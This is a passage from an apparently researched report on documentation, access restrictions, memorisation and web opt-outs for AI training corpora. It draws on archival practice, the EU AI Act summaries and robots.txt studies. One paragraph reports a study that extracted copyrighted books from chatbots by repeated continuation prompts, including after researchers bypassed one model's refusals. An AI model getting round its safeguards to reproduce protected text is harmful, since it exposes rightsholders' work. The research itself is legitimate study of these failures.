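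Maemura also argues that a documentation standard is not enough, and that trained "data archivists" should interpret the material with provenance documents as a guide. The licence audits strongly support this. GitHub and Hugging Face already had a place to state a licence, but about 70% of the datasets listed none until a team spent months reading papers. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) found a similar pattern for released models. Of the papers studied, 90.7% gave some useful clue about the model, but only 6.1% gave enough connected evidence to catalogue it reliably. Likewise, a program can fill in the address, date and file position for every page in a corpus, but only a person can explain why a site exists and who wrote for it.

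Caswell goes further than Maemura in a 2023 position paper, *Against Archival Collections as Data*, arguing that turning collections into data can remove their context and meaning. Mordell, in *Critical Questions for Archives as (Big) Data*, is more hopeful about computational methods but also asks what archives become when people treat them as data.

*Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) describes a large collection of research interviews in which nothing is overwritten. Each transcript, translation or tag is a new layer with a link back to the original. Researchers followed those links more often than the project team expected, because the original language conveyed nuances better and because the recordings revealed mistakes, such as software crediting the interviewer's words to the person interviewed. Caswell is right that the data version had lost something, but people who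 could return to the source recovered much of it.

A model in training cannot follow a link from a letter to its provenance record. However complete that record is, it stays in a separate file, and the model is trained only on the letter's words, without the rest of its folder. For training, Caswell's objection therefore still holds, at least for collections that builders break into separate pages. One partial remedy is to keep each folder together as a single document. A quarter of the text in RefinedGAW is in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, and a document of that length could hold some 300 short letters in their original order, with the archive's description at the top. Deduplication and sentence filters would have to skip such documents, and an archive could make that a condition of handing over its digitised collections.

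## Documenting the corpus and the decisions behind it

A provenance record shows where one page came from. People who want to train on a corpus, or to object to it, also need a description of the whole corpus and the choices that shaped it. Archivists have written such descriptions to common rules for decades. Machine-learning researchers began to propose their own forms in 2018. Since August 2025, EU law has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the training data.

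### How archivists describe a collection

The main international standard for archival description is the General International Standard Archival Description, or ISAD(G). The International Council on Archives published its second edition in 2000. Six of its 26 elements are essential: the reference code, title, creator, dates, extent and level of description. American archivists follow Describing Archives: A Content Standard (DACS), which the Society of American Archivists maintains. DACS also requires a summary of the contents, the conditions of access and the languages.

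The level of description is the most useful of these to a corpus builder. An archivist describes the fonds first, then each series, then files and sometimes single items. Each entry gives only the information specific to its level, so if the entry for a series lists the president's office as the creator, the entries for its folders don't repeat it. A corpus could have four levels: the corpus, the source, the site and the page. If one licence covered a whole government site, the team would record it once, in the site's entry, and it would apply to all 200,000 pages. A team could describe billions of pages this way with a few thousand entries.

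Both standards have an element for appraisal. Under ISAD(G), archivists use it to record what they have destroyed or plan to destroy, especially if this may affect how people interpret the remaining material, and, where appropriate, the authority for the action. Hanson's note on the discarded ACLU clippings is a good example. But neither standard requires the element, so the finding aid for *ACLU Memos, 1984-1987* complies even though its archivists recorded almost nothing about their decisions.

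Data curation, a younger field that borrows from archives and libraries to manage research data, has a fuller routine. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) describes curators who write an appraisal policy before judging any data and set a date for judging it again. Under a similar routine, the entry for the patient forum that the sample collecting policy excluded might look like this.

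| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Dutch patient forum, 1.2 million posts, 2009 to 2026 |
| Decision | Refused, 14 September 2026 |
| Decided by | The curator for health sources; the training team asked for a reversal, and the review committee declined |
| Ground | Clause 3: members wrote for a limited group |
| Evidence | 50 pages read; 31 describe the writer's own illness |
| Loss | Patients' own accounts of side effects, with no substitute found |
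| Look again | If the forum asks its members for consent |

The details are invented, but a curator who has just read the 50 pages could write such an entry in five minutes. For the 1,000 largest domains, this would add about 83 hours, or two weeks of work, to a review that takes three months.

### Datasheets and their relatives

Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. The version published in 2021 has 57 questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

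Several other forms followed. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. A data statement describes the speakers, the annotators and the language variety, and opens with a curation rationale that explains why the makers chose these texts. Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, arrange information in layers, from an overview down to individual decisions and the reasons for them. Croissant, a 2024 format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is machine-readable. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in the current version of Croissant. Ten hold basic facts such as name and licence, and 20 cover what the format calls responsible AI, including how the makers collected the data and what its limits are.

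The table compares the two traditions on nine questions that a user or critic of a corpus might have. The last column gives the share of datasets with the information that most closely matches each question. These figures come from *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), which checked 100 popular datasets on four download sites against a list based largely on the datasheet.

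| Question | Archival description | Datasheet | Datasets with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was it made for? | History and functions of the creator | Yes | 57% |
| Where did it come from? | Creator, chain of custody, immediate source | Yes, with method and dates of collection | 53% |
| How did the makers select it? | Appraisal element, optional | In part: sampling and cleaning | 39% |
| What did they reject? | Appraisal element, optional | In part: whether the raw data survive | 2% (other possible methods) |
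| Who decided? | Authority for the action, where appropriate | Who made, funded and collected it | 8% (people who collected it) |
| Is any of it sensitive? | Only through the access conditions | Yes, in several questions | 4% (confidentiality) |
| Who may use it, and how? | Conditions of access and reproduction | Licence, legal limits, uses to avoid | 79% (licence or terms) |
| Which version is this? | Dates of description, expected additions | Yes | 0% (older versions) |
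| What did they remove later? | Destruction done or planned | In part: errata, updates, limits on retention | 0% (errata) |

Datasheets cover a dataset's purpose and sensitivity better than archival descriptions do. On sensitivity, they prompt makers to consider offensive content, consent and whether someone could identify the people in the data. Their main gap is the appraisal record. A maker who carefully answers all 57 questions will describe the cleaning and may mention that it removed some items, but no question covers which sources the team considered and rejected, or who had the authority to reject them. Croissant has no field for this either. Its nearest field describes missing data, and Arda and colleagues found it filled in fewer than a quarter of the dataset papers they examined.

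The gap matters more for a pretraining corpus than for the datasets Gebru and colleagues mostly had in mind. A team that photographs 5,000 birds has little rejected material to describe, whereas the makers of Dolma 3 discarded nearly 99% of the pages they started with. They report how many documents remained after each stage, which is better documentation than most builders provide, but a reader would also want to know which kinds of site lost the most pages.

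### What dataset makers leave blank

Rondina and colleagues checked the documentation of 100 datasets and found that very few had more than half of the recommended information. Makers usually described what was in the data (92%) and what people had used it for (95%), but rarely when they had collected it (19%) or which uses to avoid (2%). None of the datasets had an analysis of how it might affect the people in it. The study covered only each dataset's download page, so information in an accompanying paper did not count. The results were first published at a 2023 conference, and some of the pages have probably improved since.

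Part of the pattern comes from the download sites. All 50 datasets from OpenML and the UC Irvine repository had licence information, compared with 48% of those from Hugging Face. For other items, Rondina and colleagues found nearly complete answers where a site's form has a field and nearly none where it doesn't. If this holds generally, a field for refused sources would get more answers than appeals to good practice, though the answers would probably be short.

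In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), Bhardwaj and colleagues judged the quality of dataset documentation, not just its presence. They wrote a rubric based on data curation and tried it on 25 datasets from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The rubric was difficult to apply because data curation and AI use some of the same words with different meanings, reviewers needed more curation expertise than the team had hoped, and it was unclear how much documentation a dataset's makers should be responsible for. The team revised the rubric, tested it on five more datasets, and then scored a new random sample of 30.

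The final rubric has 18 elements. For each one, two reviewers decided whether the documentation met a minimum standard and, if so, how far it met a standard of excellence. Their scores agreed closely, with a median coefficient of 0.90 where 1 is perfect, though they had discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. Every dataset met the minimum standard for purpose, suitability and reliability, which authors have to cover to get a paper accepted. None met it for environmental footprint or for a statement of how the makers' own position shaped their choices. The best dataset passed 86% of the elements, close to the 89% maximum for a dataset that failed those two, and the worst passed 39%.

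NeurIPS tightened its documentation rules between 2021 and 2023, adding requirements on metadata, long-term preservation and permanent identifiers. Over the same period, the median share of elements passed fell from 78% to 67% to 61%, and the share of datasets with a datasheet or similar form fell from 80% to 50%. With ten datasets from each year, the decline may be due to chance, but the sample contains no sign that stricter rules produced better documents.

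The way makers collect a dataset also affects how well they document it. In *TEDI*, a Sony AI study, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) drew up 143 indicators of ethical and trustworthy practice and used them to assess 114 datasets that include human voices. They counted a category of indicators as covered if the documents addressed at least one indicator in it. Even so, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets covered. Documents for scraped datasets had almost nothing on the other ethical categories. Crowdsourced datasets did better, and over half of them described some way in which participants had a say. Very few makers in any group explained how they would remove records, number versions or withdraw the dataset.

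Scraping also dominated among datasets of more than 1,000 hours, so the largest collections tended to have the least documentation. Web text corpora are larger still, and nearly all are scraped. However, Hutiri and colleagues studied only speech and video, and none of these studies sampled pretraining corpora as a group.

The most recent results are slightly better. Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers on heavily downloaded Hugging Face datasets and found that the average paper had the information for 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 90% covered intended uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection, much as Rondina and colleagues had found. Human annotators checked the records for 102 of the papers, which averaged 21.7 fields. The records for the other 500 were extracted by a language model without a human check, and those papers averaged 18.7.

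Conference rules still vary widely. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that the leading machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR required no datasheet or checklist with a new dataset, and that the main computer vision conferences did not promote them. Language technology conferences encouraged but did not require them. NeurIPS made Croissant files compulsory in 2025 and extended the requirement to the responsible-AI fields in 2026.

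### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement covers every stage of training and also applies to openly released models. How much a developer has to disclose depends on the kind of source.

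| Kind of source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | Name and link for each dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, sound or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
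| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, or information about them if they are not on the market |

The developer also describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It gives the size of the text only as one of three ranges: under a billion tokens, a billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. WebText, at perhaps ten billion tokens, and Dolma 3, at nearly six trillion, would both fall in the middle range.

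The Commission says it left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets, so the template has very little on appraisal. A developer that used only part of a public dataset must indicate its "general approach" to selecting that part. It could describe the whole reduction from 252.6 billion pages to 3.15 billion in one sentence, without mentioning what kind of text the quality classifier scored highly.

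Domain names are the most useful item for a website owner, but developers must list them only for pages they crawled themselves or had crawled on their behalf. A company that trained on Common Crawl instead names that dataset and links to it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, also reported doubts about whether the top 10% applies to each type of content or to all of them together. A large company that crawled as many domains as Common Crawl did in August 2026 would have to list about 3.3 million names. A small one would have to list 1,000, because small firms may stop at 1,000 domains or 5%, whichever is lower.

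If a rightsholder asks whether a developer scraped a particular site outside the list, the Commission recommends that the developer answer, but this is voluntary. The compulsory duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

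California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 to post a high-level summary of its training data. The summary must include, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data contains copyrighted work or personal information. It must also explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and disclose any cleaning or processing along with its aim. These last two points are closer to appraisal than anything in the EU form, and full answers to them would resemble an archivist's statement of selection criteria. But the law has no template and sets no penalty of its own, so a developer can try to satisfy each point with a sentence.

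### What developers had published by late 2026

For the first year, the largest developers published almost nothing under the EU rule. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared the documents for new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral with the template and found only brief descriptions of training data that fell far short of it. A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries from those three companies, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found none. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) suggests that developers published so little because the Commission could not yet enforce the duty, even though it already applied.

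Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They graded these on 242 points, divided between transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (easy to find and understand). The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Where it should have stated whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data, it included only an assurance that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". One person scored each document and a second checked the scores, so the grades are not two independent judgements.

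Many summaries appeared as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort works, counted 39 on 7 August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By late 2026 the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80. The lab had graded 64 of them and had preliminarily judged that 46 other models lacked a required summary. All six companies from the January search had published at least one.

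| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | PleIAs | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
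| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. In August the lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without specifying which crawls. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which site owners need to block them. Some wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

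A high grade means that a developer completed the template well, but the developer may still have revealed little about the corpus. Bria AI, which makes image models, got an A for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The grades still separate developers who tried from those who did not. PleIAs and the Swiss AI Initiative work in the open, so completing the template took them little extra work.

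The AI Office has started to press the others. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The compliance news service GRIP reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The AI Accountability Lab, citing press reports, says the Office is looking into the summaries in particular.

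### Search tools as finding aids

Readers can search the text of some open corpora. The BigScience workshop built a search tool for ROOTS that finds either an exact phrase or the passages that share the most distinctive words with a query. It shows extracts of up to 128 words, with personal details masked. What's In My Big Data, built by the Allen Institute and university researchers, also reports statistics for a whole corpus, such as the most common sites, the length of documents and the number of duplicates. This makes it closer to a finding aid than the ROOTS tool, because a reader can learn what a corpus holds without knowing what to search for.

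The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds the longest passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those made of the rarest words, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole answer. A match shows that the words were in the corpus but does not prove that the model wrote them because of that document.

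Exact search at this scale depends on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase therefore sit side by side in the list. A program finds the first by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. It finds the last the same way and counts the occurrences from the distance between the two. For a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, each search takes about 43 steps, since 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) is the first power of two above that number. Each position takes six bytes, so the list for Dolma 3 would fill about 36 terabytes, roughly one and a half times the space of the text. Ordinary cloud storage would cost about $900 a month, although quick answers need faster and more expensive disks.

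Someone who searches a corpus for a phrase from a local newspaper and finds nothing can't tell whether the crawler missed the paper, a filter rejected it or deduplication kept another version. Only a log of rejected pages would settle it, ideally one searchable with the same tool. A corpus without such a log has the same weakness as a finding aid with no appraisal note.

None of these tools works on a corpus that its owner keeps secret. Outsiders can question the model, but its answers about its training data are poor evidence because they are often made up. The owner could still offer a limited search. The ROOTS tool already shows only extracts, and a narrower service could accept a domain name and return the number of pages used, without releasing any text. That is close to what the Commission recommends for rightsholders' requests. Common Crawl also publishes an index of the addresses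 it has captured, so a newspaper that knew which crawls a developer had used could at least check whether its pages were in the raw material. A summary that leaves out the crawls prevents this check, though a developer could name them in one line.

### Who writes the documents and who reads them

Critics of documentation argue that it is written after the corpus is finished, when nobody is going to change it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite research showing that dataset makers tend to record their conclusions but not their reasons, so later users cannot reconstruct why the makers chose as they did. Winata and colleagues think that conference checks risk becoming formalities, because authors answer vaguely and reviewers lack the time to follow up. They add that dataset users seldom use the datasheets. This is an argument from a position paper, not a measurement, but the NeurIPS scores lend it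 some support, since they did not rise as the rules tightened.

The EU summaries are the best evidence on the other side, but that evidence is mixed. Six large companies went from no summaries to at least one each in under a year, most likely because fines were approaching. The threat of fines has done much less to improve the quality of the summaries. A regulator can spot a missing document at once, but has to read a vague one closely to show that it breaks the rules.

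Software can do some of the writing. For *CroissantMiner*, a language model drafted all 30 fields for each paper, and annotators rated the draft entries fully correct 83% of the time. However, the model could only extract what a paper already stated, and the annotators disagreed most about fields that needed interpretation. They agreed on the publisher's name less often than chance would predict, because some gave the site that hosts the data, some the conference and some the authors' employer. Since experts couldn't agree on who published a dataset, software is unlikely to work out who decided what to leave out of it.

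Information about a curation decision has to come from the people who made it, at the time they made it. Archives also employ someone to answer the questions that a finding aid leaves open, but Rondina and colleagues found contact details for the owner of only 30 of the 100 datasets they examined. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that NeurIPS appoint reviewers who judge only the documentation and whose opinion counts towards acceptance. Their own reviewers eventually needed about an hour per dataset. At that rate, having two such reviewers read each of the 987 submissions to the conference's 2023 dataset track would have taken about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year.

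A corpus team can also require that the decision to admit a source be documented before the source is used. Each page's provenance record would already hold the number of the decision that admitted its site. The pipeline could skip any site without a decision number, or set its pages aside until a curator has written the entry. The training team would then have a reason to want the documentation finished, because it could not use the pages until then.

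## Restricting access to sensitive material

The patient forum that the sample collecting policy excluded holds accounts of illness that may exist nowhere else. Its members might let medical researchers read their posts but object to their use in training a chatbot. A corpus team that can only include or delete the posts cannot accommodate both preferences. An archive could keep the posts and decide who may use them, for what, and when.

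### How archives restrict access

The simplest restriction is a closure period. Princeton University, for example, closes student records for 75 years. Donors can also set conditions. In 1956 Emily Hale gave Princeton more than a thousand letters from the poet T. S. Eliot, on the condition that nobody read them until 50 years after both had died. The library opened them in January 2020.

Other rules control where and how people read. The Bibliothèque nationale de France archives French websites that anyone could once open at home. But Jaillant and Caputo (2022) point out in *Unlocking digital archives* that readers must now pass an interview to get a reader's pass, then travel to the library or one of a few partners. The UK Data Service, which holds research data, uses three tiers. Anyone can download open data, registered users can get safeguarded data, and only trained and approved researchers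 can work with controlled data, inside a secure system.

Communities can set access rules too. Mukurtu, a free program for managing digital collections, grew out of an archive made with the Warumungu people of Australia's Northern Territory. Communities use it to write cultural protocols, which might limit a recording to women or to one family.

The International Council on Archives adopted its Principles of Access to Archives in 2012. Under these principles, archives should tell the public that closed material exists, give each restriction a clear basis and a stated duration, treat users equally, and let them appeal against a refusal. Victims of serious crimes under international law should be able to see the evidence they need, even in closed records. Archivists should have access to all closed material and take part in decisions about it. The Society of American Archivists and the Association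 of College and Research Libraries have a joint statement on access, under which repositories should discourage donors from imposing unreasonable restrictions and should not give any researcher exclusive use of a collection.

Archives often break these rules with digital records. The British Library acquired the papers of the poet Wendy Cope in 2011, including 25,556 emails. When Jaillant and Caputo wrote a decade later, readers could not see the collection, find it in the catalogue or learn when it would open. At one minute per email, one person could read them all in about 430 hours, or under three months of full-time work. Jaillant and Caputo suspect that libraries close whole collections partly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

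In a sensitivity review, reviewers find the parts of records that must stay closed so that the archive can open the rest. British government departments do this before they transfer records to The National Archives, normally by the time the records are 20 years old. They look for information that freedom of information law exempts from release, such as details about living people or matters that could damage relations with another country. They can close a whole file or black out one paragraph, and an independent advisory council examines their requests for closure.

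Departments could review paper this way, but their shared drives and mailboxes hold far too much to read. Keyword searches are a poor substitute. When a British Library curator ran ePADD on Cope's emails, it flagged the word "mushroom" in a shopping list because its lexicon lists mushrooms as a drug. In 2016 The National Archives published research on software that lawyers use to search companies' emails for evidence. Such software can group and rank documents so that reviewers first read the ones most likely to be sensitive, but people still have to make the final judgment.

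### Between including and deleting

Corpus builders usually either keep a page or drop it, and the pages they keep go into both the public download and the model. There are a few exceptions. The BigScience workshop released part of ROOTS only on request, and GPT-NL's developers train on publishers' text that they cannot pass on.

Training tends to eliminate the options between open access and exclusion. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5*, which describes the second version of the open Swiss model, that they excluded every dataset licensed only for research or non-commercial use. Most of the team work at universities and could probably have studied those datasets lawfully. But they release the model under a licence that allows commercial use, so a restriction on the data would not carry over to the model's users.

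The table applies four intermediate options to the patient forum.

| Option | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download: users identify themselves and accept terms | Keeps out automated copying, and tells the team whom to notify if a member withdraws a post | Any user can repost the file |
| Secure access for vetted researchers, with no training | The posts stay on the team's computers, and staff check what leaves | Very little, but few people can use the posts |
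| A separate model trained on the posts | The general model never learns from them | The separate model may reproduce posts, so it needs restrictions of its own |
| A licence that limits use | The team has grounds to act against misuse | Nothing stops people who ignore the licence or never see it |

Access gates are common on download sites, but most check very little. Xu and colleagues put the Apertus 1.5 models behind a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the team send updates, which is useful when something has to be withdrawn. The gate does not check what users intend to do with the models.

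Secure access is the closest equivalent of a reading room. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries with millions of digitised books, lets scholars analyse books that are still in copyright. Scholars run their programs on a locked virtual computer, and staff review the results before releasing them. This would suit a linguist or an auditor studying a corpus, but not a developer training a model, because staff cannot review a trained model the way they review a table of word counts.

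A separate model would suit the forum better. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a language model built from modules. An owner of private text can train a module on it without sharing the text, and the model runs with or without that module. A hospital could train a module on the forum's posts and use it only on its own computers.

Use-limited licences are the weakest option because licence terms seldom survive when people pass data on, as Jewitt and colleagues found. Publishers still want them, and News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) urges Common Crawl to prohibit unauthorised use of publishers' content, including for AI. Such terms would at least warn developers who read them.

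### Training as a form of access

When a historian reads a closed file, the archive has a record of who read it, and the historian leaves with notes. Training a model on a corpus stores some of the text in the model's parameters, and anyone who can use the model may be able to extract it. Restricting access to the corpus therefore does little to protect text that a published model has already memorised.

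*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much text from books such models have memorised. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least 50% for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% of the book for the largest model in Meta's first Llama series. A 50% probability requires the model to give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%, since 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5. The models had memorised little of most other books.

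Commercial developers add safeguards, but these do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four chatbots by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96%, though only after the researchers bypassed its refusals, and GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. The developers have since replaced all four models, which date from 2025.

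Language models cannot memorise all their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds at larger sizes, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 32 gigabytes. The first Apertus model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 60 terabytes of text. Models mostly memorise text that recurs, such as famous novels and widely copied pages. The 1961 letter about the sister's hospital stay, which survives deduplication in one or two copies, is probably safe from exact reproduction. That is weak assurance for a psychiatric history, though, and copies that deduplication misses raise the risk.

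Developers can also change how they train the model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) used a method called the Goldfish objective, which ignores the model's errors on about one token in 50. The preceding words determine which tokens it skips, so it skips the same ones in every identical copy of a passage. The model then has to guess those tokens when reciting the passage. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps, and if the model fills each correctly half the time, it will recite the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts. The team tested the method by planting passages from old books in the training data between one and 128 times each, and it strongly suppressed exact recall even at 128 repetitions.

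This method works less well on copies that differ slightly, because different preceding words lead to different gaps. It also protects only the wording. A model that cannot recite the letter might still have learned that a named woman spent time in a psychiatric hospital, and the family would object to that just as much. When the facts themselves are sensitive, the only dependable restriction is to keep the material out of any model the public can use.

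### Text that is public but was never meant for training

Few people who write on the web have agreed to let their writing be used to train a model. The AiLECS Lab in Australia, which builds image datasets, holds that consent must be freely given, obtained before use, informed, specific to a purpose and open to withdrawal. Posting on a forum in 2009 meets none of these conditions for AI training, even if the post is easy to find.

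Developers rely instead on robots.txt, which dates from the 1990s. It has two weaknesses as a form of consent. First, a site's owner decides on behalf of the people who wrote for it or appear in it, so the company that runs the patient forum would decide for its members. Second, each rule applies to a named crawler rather than to a particular use of the data. Drawing on the audit described below, *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed replacement, notes that publishers who want to stop commercial training often block archives and researchers too.

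That audit came from the Data Provenance Initiative, which also ran the licence audits. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the sites behind the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora. They took the 3,950 sites that supplied the most text and a random sample of 10,000 others, then used the Internet Archive's stored copies to follow each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt shut out at least one crawler run by an AI developer, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) later checked the million most visited websites for rules against GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data.

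| Date | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Text from the largest sites in the three corpora, restricted by robots.txt | Under 3% |
| April 2024 | The same | 20% to 33% |
| April 2024 | All text in the three corpora, restricted by robots.txt | 5% to 7% |
| April 2024 | All text in the three corpora, restricted by terms of service | 45% to 55% |
| September 2025 | The million most visited sites, blocking GPTBot | 10.6% |
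| September 2025 | The thousand most visited sites, blocking GPTBot | 25.2% |
| September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets, blocking GPTBot | 34.2% |

The 2024 figures measure text and the 2025 figures measure sites, so they do not form a single trend. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises another study, which found slower growth after the first surge and a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers. The mismatch between robots.txt and terms of service matters more than the pace of growth. Longpre and colleagues found that the two often contradict each other, and that most crawlers ignore the terms because software cannot easily read them.

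A missing robots.txt file is also hard to interpret. In September 2025, 44% of the million most visited sites had no such file, and Longpre and colleagues decline to treat its absence as consent. An existing rule may not reflect the owner's choice either, since Cloudflare, which provides network services to many websites, has announced that it will add a line about AI use to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

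Not every crawler obeys robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 which found that the declared crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. But *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a report that 30% of all scrapes violate it. Both can be true, because some scrapers hide their identity. A site's text can also reach a training corpus indirectly. If the site blocks GPTBot but allows the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, its text may appear in their conversations, which a developer might then train on.

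On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a newer signal that deals with the problem of naming crawlers. It is a robots.txt rule that names AI training where a crawler's name would normally go. A site can use it to refuse training everywhere except, for example, its press kit. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. Anthropic has begun work without giving a date, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives only "the coming months" as its timing.

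Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that the proposed AI training opt-out has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets internet standards. It is one Anthropic engineer's draft, though support from the four largest search and AI companies may make it the standard in practice. Cooper mainly criticizes it for covering only training. A publisher still has no equally simple way to accept search engines while refusing other uses, such as a chatbot reading a page to answer a question.

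### Applying opt-outs to old crawls

Microsoft will read the new signal as it crawls, so pages it already holds would be unaffected. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied current refusals to past crawls. They listed the million English domains and the million non-English domains that supply the most web text, and downloaded each site's robots.txt in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text.

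The loss seems to do little harm. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without text from sites that had opted out. The models trained without it had almost the same general knowledge and memorised less copyrighted material, but they did worse on medical subjects, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text. A larger model might lose more, since it can learn more from rare text.

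Applying current robots.txt rules to pages crawled earlier raises problems familiar to archivists. If a domain has changed hands, the new owner's robots.txt governs pages that someone else wrote. If a site has closed, there is no file to check, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues keep its text. The Lucie corpus excludes sites without a file. Neither approach establishes what the writers wanted, but exclusion is closer to how an archive treats a sensitive collection when it cannot reach the donor.

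The default for pages whose opt-out status is unknown can determine the size of a corpus. Xu and colleagues considered keeping only the pages of one image-and-text dataset, MINT-1T, whose domains appeared in their database of robots.txt files. That would have discarded about 96% of the dataset, while removing only the known refusals discarded about 2%. Most of the difference comes from domains missing from the database, not from owners' objections. Some other image datasets record only where an image was hosted, so the team could not apply opt-outs to them.

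Corpus builders can also find refusals through Common Crawl. In September 2025 it began publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of its data did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) reports that the registry includes the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, as well as more than 900 news sites under a single entry from the News/Media Alliance.

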